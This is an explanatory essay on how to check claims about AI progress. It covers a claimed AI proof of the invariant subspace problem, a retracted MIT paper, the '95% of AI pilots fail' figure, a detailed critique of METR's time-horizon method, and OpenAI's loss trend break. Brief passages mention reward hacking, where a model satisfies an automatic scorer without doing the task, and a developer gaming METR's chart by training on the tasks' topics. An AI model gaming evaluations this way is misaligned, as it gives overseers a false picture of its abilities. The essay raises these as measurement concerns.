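In December 2026 Anthropic announced a much harder result, which outsiders could check within days. It concerns linear operators, rules that move the points of a space while keeping straight lines through the origin straight. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every such operator maps some line through the origin into itself, though it may stretch it. Such a line is an invariant subspace. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex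 Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

Experts had announced answers to the invariant subspace problem before. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes. Within days somebody found a gap in the proof, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper because they could not close it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a wider class of spaces, also announced a proof that the answer was yes, but other mathematicians never endorsed it. Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace, and the paper with the proof is five pages long.

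Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. A reader then has to trust only the checking program, the basic axioms and the translation of the theorem into Lean, so the length of the proof no longer matters much. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took experts months to verify. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Lean version, written by Claude, that ran to 13 million lines. That is too many for anyone to sensibly check, but a reader can still check the statement of the theorem, which is short.

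The statement needs that check because Lean cannot verify that a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. If the new result had been formally stated for Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, Lean would have accepted a correct proof. But Enflo and Charles Read had already proved that result in the 1980s.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checks both the proof and the statement it proves. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages. They found no gaps and no axioms beyond the usual three. They then traced every definition in the statement back to Lean's standard mathematics library and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. As a further test, they deleted the requirement that the subspace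 be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the proof.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras lists small differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. These differences affect the proof but not the theorem. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a full explanation of the construction for human readers.

Readers can check this claim themselves, so Anthropic's commercial interest in the answer makes no difference. To check Weil's claim, they had to know the literature or rely on someone who did.

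But a formal proof does not record how it was found. According to Anthropic, an internal research model obtained the proof on 14 November, and its researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Nine days earlier, the model had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier question. The Lean files contain nothing about the cost, the number of failed attempts or how much people helped. So although the theorem is certain, a claim that AI can produce such proofs cheaply or without help would still depend on the company's account.

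### A disowned paper and a failure rate

Readers can seldom check claims about AI's effect on work or science this way, because the evidence is usually private data. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported on 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. He wrote that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and many people cited it as evidence that AI was already speeding up science.

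In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper, and Acemoglu and Autor took them to MIT. In May MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

The paper would have passed a superficial check. The tasks, dates and outcomes in the news reports matched those in the source, and the design, in which the company gave teams the tool at different times, was sensible. But Toner-Rodgers had not named the company, so nobody could ask it for confirmation or repeat the analysis. Praise from famous economists showed that the result was plausible and important, but not that anyone had checked the data.

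MIT did not publish the findings of its review either, citing student privacy. Readers therefore have to trust the university about the fault, as they had trusted the author about the result. They can still be sure that the paper no longer supports any claim, including the opposite one, that AI does not help materials scientists.

Three months later, a report from NANDA, a project at MIT, led to headlines that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, and the figure spread just as quickly among people who doubted AI. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted an AI tool as a success if it had moved beyond the pilot stage and users or managers credited it with a marked effect on productivity or profit. Everything else fell into the 95%, including tools that were still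 on trial and tools whose effect nobody had measured.

The denominator also differed from the one in the headlines. For AI tools built for a particular task, the authors reported that 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached successful use. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 25%. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran one. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the authors reported that about 40% of organisations had deployed one.

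| Claim | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations without a successful task-specific tool | 100% − 5% | 95% |
| Organisations that piloted such a tool without success | 1 − 5 ÷ 20 | 75% |

Even 75% is a rough figure. If the percentages came from the 52 organisations in the interviews, 5% is two or three of them. The authors called the numbers only directionally accurate. NANDA also develops technical infrastructure for AI agents, and the authors recommended systems of that kind, so they had some interest in finding that ordinary tools fall short.

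The larger error was to use the figure as evidence about AI progress. It reflects how companies chose, introduced and measured certain products in early 2025. Models can improve greatly while a company fails to connect them to its records, and a product may succeed without any recent advance in AI.

### When two reports count as one

Both MIT cases drew wide coverage, and a reader who saw the same figure in ten places could easily have mistaken that for ten confirmations. This is false corroboration, or counting one piece of evidence more than once.

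Counting two reports from the same dataset as independent overstates the evidence for a claim. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Seeing the report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by three. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by three again, for a total of nine, but a second report from the same dataset adds nothing. If the claim started with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, two independent reports would raise it to 69%, while two from the same dataset would raise it to 43%.

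People often can't tell whether a second writer did any checking. Suppose each researcher who investigates the claim supports it 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, which gives the factor of three. The second writer copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise investigates independently. The factor for two supporting reports is

combined factor = 3 × (*c* + 0.6 × (1 − *c*)) ÷ (*c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*))

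| Chance that the second writer copied | Combined factor | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 69% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 63% |
| 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 100% | 3 | 43% |

The factor falls fastest as the chance of copying first rises from zero. A 50% chance lowers it from nine to four, most of the way to three. A false claim gets a second supporting report mainly through copying, so even a small chance of copying makes agreement much less informative.

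Bouchard gives the example of people who habitually cite *AI 2027* and METR's chart as two pieces of evidence that AGI is near. One of the two *AI 2027* models extends METR's time horizons. The other starts from RE-Bench, which METR also built and whose seven tasks are among the 170 behind the original chart. *AI 2027* adds judgements to this data, but they are not a second measurement. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, the chart and both models are wrong for the same reason.

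Sceptics also mistake repeated coverage for independent evidence. Articles about the 95% figure all rely on one report. eWeek, The Decoder and Olson all based their accounts of the Erdős episode on the same few posts, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond what Weil and Bloom wrote.

Whether two sources are independent depends on the error in question. Nguyen and Fithian recalculated METR's horizons with different statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and its estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10% across methods. That is good evidence against a mistake in METR's calculations, but little evidence about the choice of tasks, because both analyses used METR's own results. ErnestScribbler also notes that the measured growth rate could be wrong if stronger people attempted the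 harder tasks, which outsiders cannot test without more data from METR.

The audit of the invariant subspace proof has the same structure. With three separate checkers, it is very unlikely that a programming error caused a false step to be accepted. But all three would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem, so the auditors had to examine the theorem's statement separately.

### What each kind of claim needs

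To check a claim about a single achievement, a reader needs the work itself, a thorough search for earlier solutions and an account of what people contributed. One genuine success refutes the claim that AI cannot do something, but it does not show how often AI succeeds, because people rarely publish failures. The mathematician Terence Tao gave this warning in January 2026, when a new database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

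A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and counted only solutions that passed in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, and Epoch AI reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Anyone who quotes the 3% should therefore also give the budget, the model and how Bloom chose the problems, since an easier set would give a higher score.

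A trend needs several comparable scores over a stated period. In the Erdős results, the database showed 1% to 2% in January 2026, a DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%) in May, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 3%. These figures do not establish a trend of slow progress, because the problems, the budgets and the number of attempts all changed, and the last set was much harder than the others. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same problems at the same cost. To support a forecast, the trend should also appear when other researchers test for it on tasks they chose themselves.

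Claims about AI's effect on work or science need a comparison with similar people who did not have the AI, and an outcome that the researchers defined before they saw the results. The NANDA report had no comparison group. Toner-Rodgers described one, but readers could not confirm that the data were real. When a company will not let researchers publish its data, an independent auditor can inspect the records and confirm where they came from.

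## How the time horizon is calculated and how precise it is

METR publishes the results of the AI attempts behind its time horizons, so outsiders can recalculate the horizons. Those who have done so mostly agree with METR about how fast the horizons have grown. The horizon of any single model is much less certain, and so is what a horizon measures.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, uses 228 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds. HCAST has 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench has five AI research tasks, each rated at eight hours.

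For the original version, Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts by paid professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. METR generally gives these people the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). METR leaves out failed attempts, which made up about half of the original attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. For 29% of the current tasks, it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

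Each model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, success means reaching a threshold that represents human performance. METR's staff also look for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, and change the score where necessary.

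METR fits a separate curve to each model's results:

success probability = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

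When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and solving for the length gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have quite different 80% horizons. The table shows this for a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Task length | Success if *β* = 0.6 | Success if *β* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
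| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 22% |
| **80% horizon** | **1.2 hours** | **2.6 hours** |

The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, many of which a model either always completes or always fails. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. A model got the same result every time on 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% if attempts at a task were independent. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to work than the 50% figure suggests.

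METR does not report horizons at 99% success, although many uses of AI need that reliability. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's lead authors, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What the error bars cover

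METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling, also called bootstrapping. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve again and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results and shows roughly how much a horizon might have changed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

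The interval can be very wide. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he could not say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR's January revision narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 from about 3.5 doublings to 2.1, mainly by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

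The revision also showed how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate.

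The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share 155 tasks. It thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two doubling times measure slightly different things.

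The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In the original paper, the doubling time was 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240, or less than 20% either way, whereas a typical horizon was uncertain by a factor of two. The growth rate is more certain because the errors in different models' horizons are closely related. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. When all the horizons are too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up, but its slope stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

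### Choices that change the newest estimates

Intervals from resampling assume that the curve has the right shape and that the task lengths are correct. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry tested these assumptions, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program used regularization, a penalty on steep slopes that statisticians use to stop a curve from following chance patterns too closely. The penalty was too strong and made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend slightly too steep. The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

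Because of the curve's shape, a strong model's failures on very short tasks lengthen its estimated time horizon. METR's formula gives such a model an almost certain chance of success on these tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail at something easy. In the calculation, a failure at a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily as one at a task with a 50% chance. These failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

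Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although its results were strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A model can therefore get a longer 50% horizon partly by failing at easy tasks.

He then tried about ten other curves. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of 1.5 between them, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. To compare the curves, he left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on that family. METR's own formula with the same slope for all models predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8.4 hours. METR's higher figure comes from a curve that predicted somewhat worse.

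A few tasks can also change the result a lot. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and when Barry used only the private ones, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by 5% to 10%. The fall came almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 0% to 50%. Such a jump could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of the same type, so Barry suspects that the fall mainly reflects the noise in a result based on so few tasks.

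*How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar concern about the estimates for 2025, which depended heavily on 14 tasks of one to four hours. Since METR had published the tasks' topics, a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth does not rest on those tasks alone, since the trend appears over six years and in other datasets.

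The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it lists as longest, because tasks often rank that high partly through overestimation. The time horizons of the strongest models are the most affected because they depend on those tasks.

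To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extended the relationship back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is an extrapolation, and Barry cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for the leading models.

When the calculation uses only private tasks, a shared slope and the correction for noise, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half of METR's estimate. A forecast starting from this value instead of METR's would need 1.1 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon, which would delay it by almost eight months if the horizon doubles every seven months. The value is still just within METR's interval for the model, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

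But some corrections lengthen the horizon. If someone works for eight hours and fails, the task probably takes that person more than eight hours, so leaving such attempts out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including failures lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He adds that using the ordinary average of the times from successful attempts, instead of the geometric mean, would raise the average length by about 25%.

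The table compares the effects on the newest models and on the trend.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks METR happened to choose | A factor of two or more either way | About 19% either way in the original paper |
| Regularization mistake, now corrected | Up to 20% lower after correction | Had made the trend slightly too steep |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other curves | Recent growth may look too fast |
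| Public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them | Little, except at the last point |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower after correction | Little before Opus 4.5, then too steep |
| Failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher if included | Doubling time changes by under 10% |
| Human times too long by the same factor | Too high by that factor | None |

The 80% horizon is even less certain. Most of Barry's alternative curves lengthen it, in some cases to double METR's figure, whereas Moss argues that METR's figure is about ten times too long. Moss reasons that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. However, METR fits its curve to results on both easy and hard tasks, so the curve should already reflect some of this variation, and a tenfold correction seems too large. Moss says the correction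 would change forecasts by no more than about a year. That is roughly right if the horizon doubles every 131 days, but if it doubles every seven months, a tenfold correction changes forecasts by almost two years.

### Who the humans are

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects most strongly to the human completion times. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. Witkin thinks such a small, biased sample cannot show how long a task takes people in general. He argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark.

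He also criticises the engineers' pay of $50 to $100 an hour, because slower work earned more. METR offered the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. But someone who spends an extra tenth of the average time earns a tenth of that bonus in additional wages, so they earn more on average unless the delay lowers their chance of being fastest by more than ten percentage points.

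The incentive to work slowly is a flaw, but it should have little effect on the trend. Wages and bonus both increase in proportion to task length, so the incentive is about equally strong on a one-hour task and an eight-hour task. If people responded by taking 20% longer on every task, every horizon would be 20% too long and the doubling time would not change.

Witkin's best evidence that the times are too long is METR's own finding that, on a small set of repairs to its software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to all tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew the project well. METR accepts that its times describe a new employee or freelancer better than an experienced insider.

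After Witkin published an earlier version of his critique, people repeatedly replied that a constant error would leave the trend intact. He answers that the error probably grows with task length, because a specialist saves little time on a five-minute task but may save a great deal on a long one. The true trend would then be slower. Growth from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes amounts to 11.7 doublings, and part of it would disappear if METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by some factor and the shortest not at all.

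| Longest tasks overstated by a factor of | Doublings that remain | Doubling time, if METR's is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 11.7 | 7 months |
| 2 | 10.7 | 7.7 months |
| 5 | 9.4 | 8.7 months |
| 18 | 7.5 | 11 months |
| 57 | 5.9 | 14 months |

Even the largest ratio METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times would lengthen the doubling time only to about 11 months. Some of Witkin's other evidence suggests that the true trend is faster than the measured one. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This fixed time inflates the measured length of short tasks proportionally more than that of long ones, so the early horizons are too long and the measured growth since then is too small.

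Witkin is right that METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact, and he expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. But the calculation relied on the spread among METR's own contractors, so it does not address the complaint that those contractors are unrepresentative. ErnestScribbler also found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

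Kwa still stands by the long-run trend and says that estimating it mattered more than the exact horizon of any model. His main argument for trusting the trend is that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. He does not think it matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

This defence is much weaker for short periods. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, about ten months apart, the horizon rose from two hours to 12 hours, or 2.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about four months. If METR overstated Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of two but did not overstate o3's, the true doubling time would be over six months. Kwa also reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of the longest tasks are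 only estimates.

### What a longer horizon means

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, the time horizon might still lack construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions for any measure that expresses AI ability on an outside scale, such as human time. The table gives the evidence on these questions for METR's tasks.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real work of interest? | Only partly, since all are self-contained and have automatic scoring |
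| Is one number for ability and one for difficulty enough? | Largely, since models tend to succeed at the same tasks (average correlation 0.73) |
| Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and is it accurate? | Doubtful, given the small sample and the many estimates |
| Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI? | Yes overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes |
| Does the same multiple of human time always mean the same increase in difficulty? | No, the increase is much smaller between 2 and 30 minutes |

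Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. METR's formula takes for granted that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Their Model 1 replaces this assumption with a flexible curve, *f*, that converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every AI model:

log odds of success = *α* − *β* × *f*(log *t*)

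where *α* is the AI model's ability. Model 2 also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, lets tasks in the same family resemble one another, and allows for the fact that repeated attempts usually have the same result.

They tested these statistical models by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both models did better on all 12 than METR's formula with a shared slope, which itself did better than METR's usual version on 11. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the three curves nearly coincide, so the new method does not improve the estimates for the models that forecasters care about most.

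The conversion curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in ability can greatly lengthen the time horizon in that range. Suppose, for illustration, that two-minute tasks have a difficulty of 5.0, 30-minute tasks 5.2 and five-hour tasks 7.0. An AI model whose ability rises from 5.0 to 5.2 increases its horizon 15-fold, from two minutes to 30. Its ability must then rise nine times as much, to 7.0, to increase the horizon another tenfold, to five hours. METR's chart would show the smaller improvement in ability as the larger step.

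The flat stretch also makes horizons in that range unstable, because a slight change in success rates moves the crossing point a long way. That may be partly why METR's estimates for GPT-4 changed so much in January.

One of Nguyen and Fithian's results favours METR. On a suitable scale, the ability scores from Model 2 matched METR's time horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Model 2's own time horizons did. METR's method uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in one range has little influence on the overall estimate. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well, though its label is slightly misleading because its units are not exactly human minutes.

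Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither they nor METR used release dates to estimate the horizons, so the straight line on the chart was not built into the estimates.

### Saturation in 2026

By early 2026, the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that few remained to distinguish between them. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but the interval for its time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave the model's estimated time horizon as 12 hours but advised against taking the figure literally.

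METR's formula shows why the intervals became so wide. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of the tasks that take eight hours, its 50% horizon is

*h* = 8 hours × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon if *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 33 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours |

METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate on them is about three tasks. Succeeding at three more doubles the horizon. No task is longer than 30 hours, so any horizon above that is extrapolated from the assumed shape of the curve.

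On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the chart's last point. By August METR had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR cites limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record, so the missing results are not evidence of how good those models are.

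Saturation also affects the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic analysis of AI coding agents, fits its trend only to models with 50% horizons of up to 16 hours, following METR's rule. This removes the least reliable values, but it also selects models by their measured horizons. If two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, and noise puts one at 10 and the other at 26, only the first stays in the trend, which makes progress at the end look slower than it was. Once every leading model exceeds 16 hours, the trend contains no information about recent progress.

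The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Three successful attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours of work. If half of all attempts failed, as in the original study, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total would be about 12,000 hours, nearly five times what METR used for its original paper. At METR's hourly rates, that would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million before bonuses.

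In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with a larger set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, the additions include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new chart. The extra tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but relying on estimated task lengths makes the horizons more sensitive to errors in those estimates. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who adds longer tasks also plot their difficulty for AI models, because the conversion curve could be flat or steep there too.

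## What the sudden accelerations of 2026 show

By autumn 2026 the strongest models had outgrown most of METR's original tasks, so much of the new evidence about the pace of progress came from other measures. OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall much faster early in the year, and Anthropic's models started to gain on a capability index about twice as fast as before. Both changes look like trend breaks, meaning lasting changes in a trend's slope. A forecaster has to know what caused each change before extending the new slope, because some causes would sustain the new pace and others would soon run out.

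### OpenAI's loss record

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The second line is based on at most six models, released over about nine months. OpenAI published losses for 13 models, and at least seven of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2) came out before the break. The table extends both slopes by two years from a loss of 0.76, which one of OpenAI's latest models reached.

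| | At the old slope | At the new slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss over two years | 0.044 | 0.312 |
| Loss at the end | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Typical probability given to the right next piece of text (now 47%) | 49% | 64% |

Two more years at the new slope would lower the loss by more than it has fallen since GPT-3.5, whereas the old slope would barely change it. The new slope can't last long, because the loss would reach zero in under five years and cannot go lower. The true floor is above zero, since nobody can predict unseen code perfectly.

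The sevenfold ratio also depends on how one describes the years before the break. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by about 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The first line averages these two periods, so its slope of 0.022 describes neither. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

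Some of the 13 points may not be independent either. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. Losses this close suggest that OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model, in which case the three points come from a single pretraining run.

Part of the curve's shape could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new one cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, the average loss per piece rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a text with a total loss of 900 scores 0.90 when cut into 1,000 pieces and 0.95 when cut into 950. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide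 some of the progress made around 2024 and make the first line too flat, but it would not explain a fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

Training data are a more serious complication. A model does better on a fixed text if it has trained on similar text, whether or not it is more capable in general. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used small models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, rather than loss, to compare training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It found that better data had improved computing efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs had improved it 3.7-fold. OpenAI's test text is its own code, so if the company added a lot of good code to its training data in 2026, its models'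 loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other writing.

### Three explanations and what they predict

If the acceleration is real, one explanation is that AI now helps researchers find better training methods. The resulting models help them find the next ones, so if this is right, the fast pace should last or even increase. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. This forecast is not evidence that AI caused the change in February.

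Another explanation is computing power. A company can get a lower loss without new ideas by training a much larger model, but only for as long as it can keep enlarging its training runs. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a third explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI made a one-off recovery. gw says it is common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the break, its co-founder Greg Brockman described a new model, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used its existing computing power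 for a few larger runs. There was time for this in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

A rough calculation is consistent with the steep fall being partly catch-up after a stall. The steep line falls by about 0.12 between February and mid-November. If that fall made up for two lost years as well as covering those nine months, the underlying rate was about 0.044 a year. This is twice the average before the break, but that average includes the stall. Mowshowitz also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But the flat stretch does not show why pretraining stalled. OpenAI may have failed to scale it up, or may have chosen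 to spend the money on reinforcement learning.

| Explanation | Loss at OpenAI over the next two years | Loss at other companies | Loss for a given amount of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Keeps falling at the 2026 pace or faster, until it nears the floor | Also falls faster, wherever researchers have similar AI | Falls faster than before |
| More computing power | Falls quickly only while training runs keep growing as fast | Falls faster only where training runs grew | Falls no faster than before |
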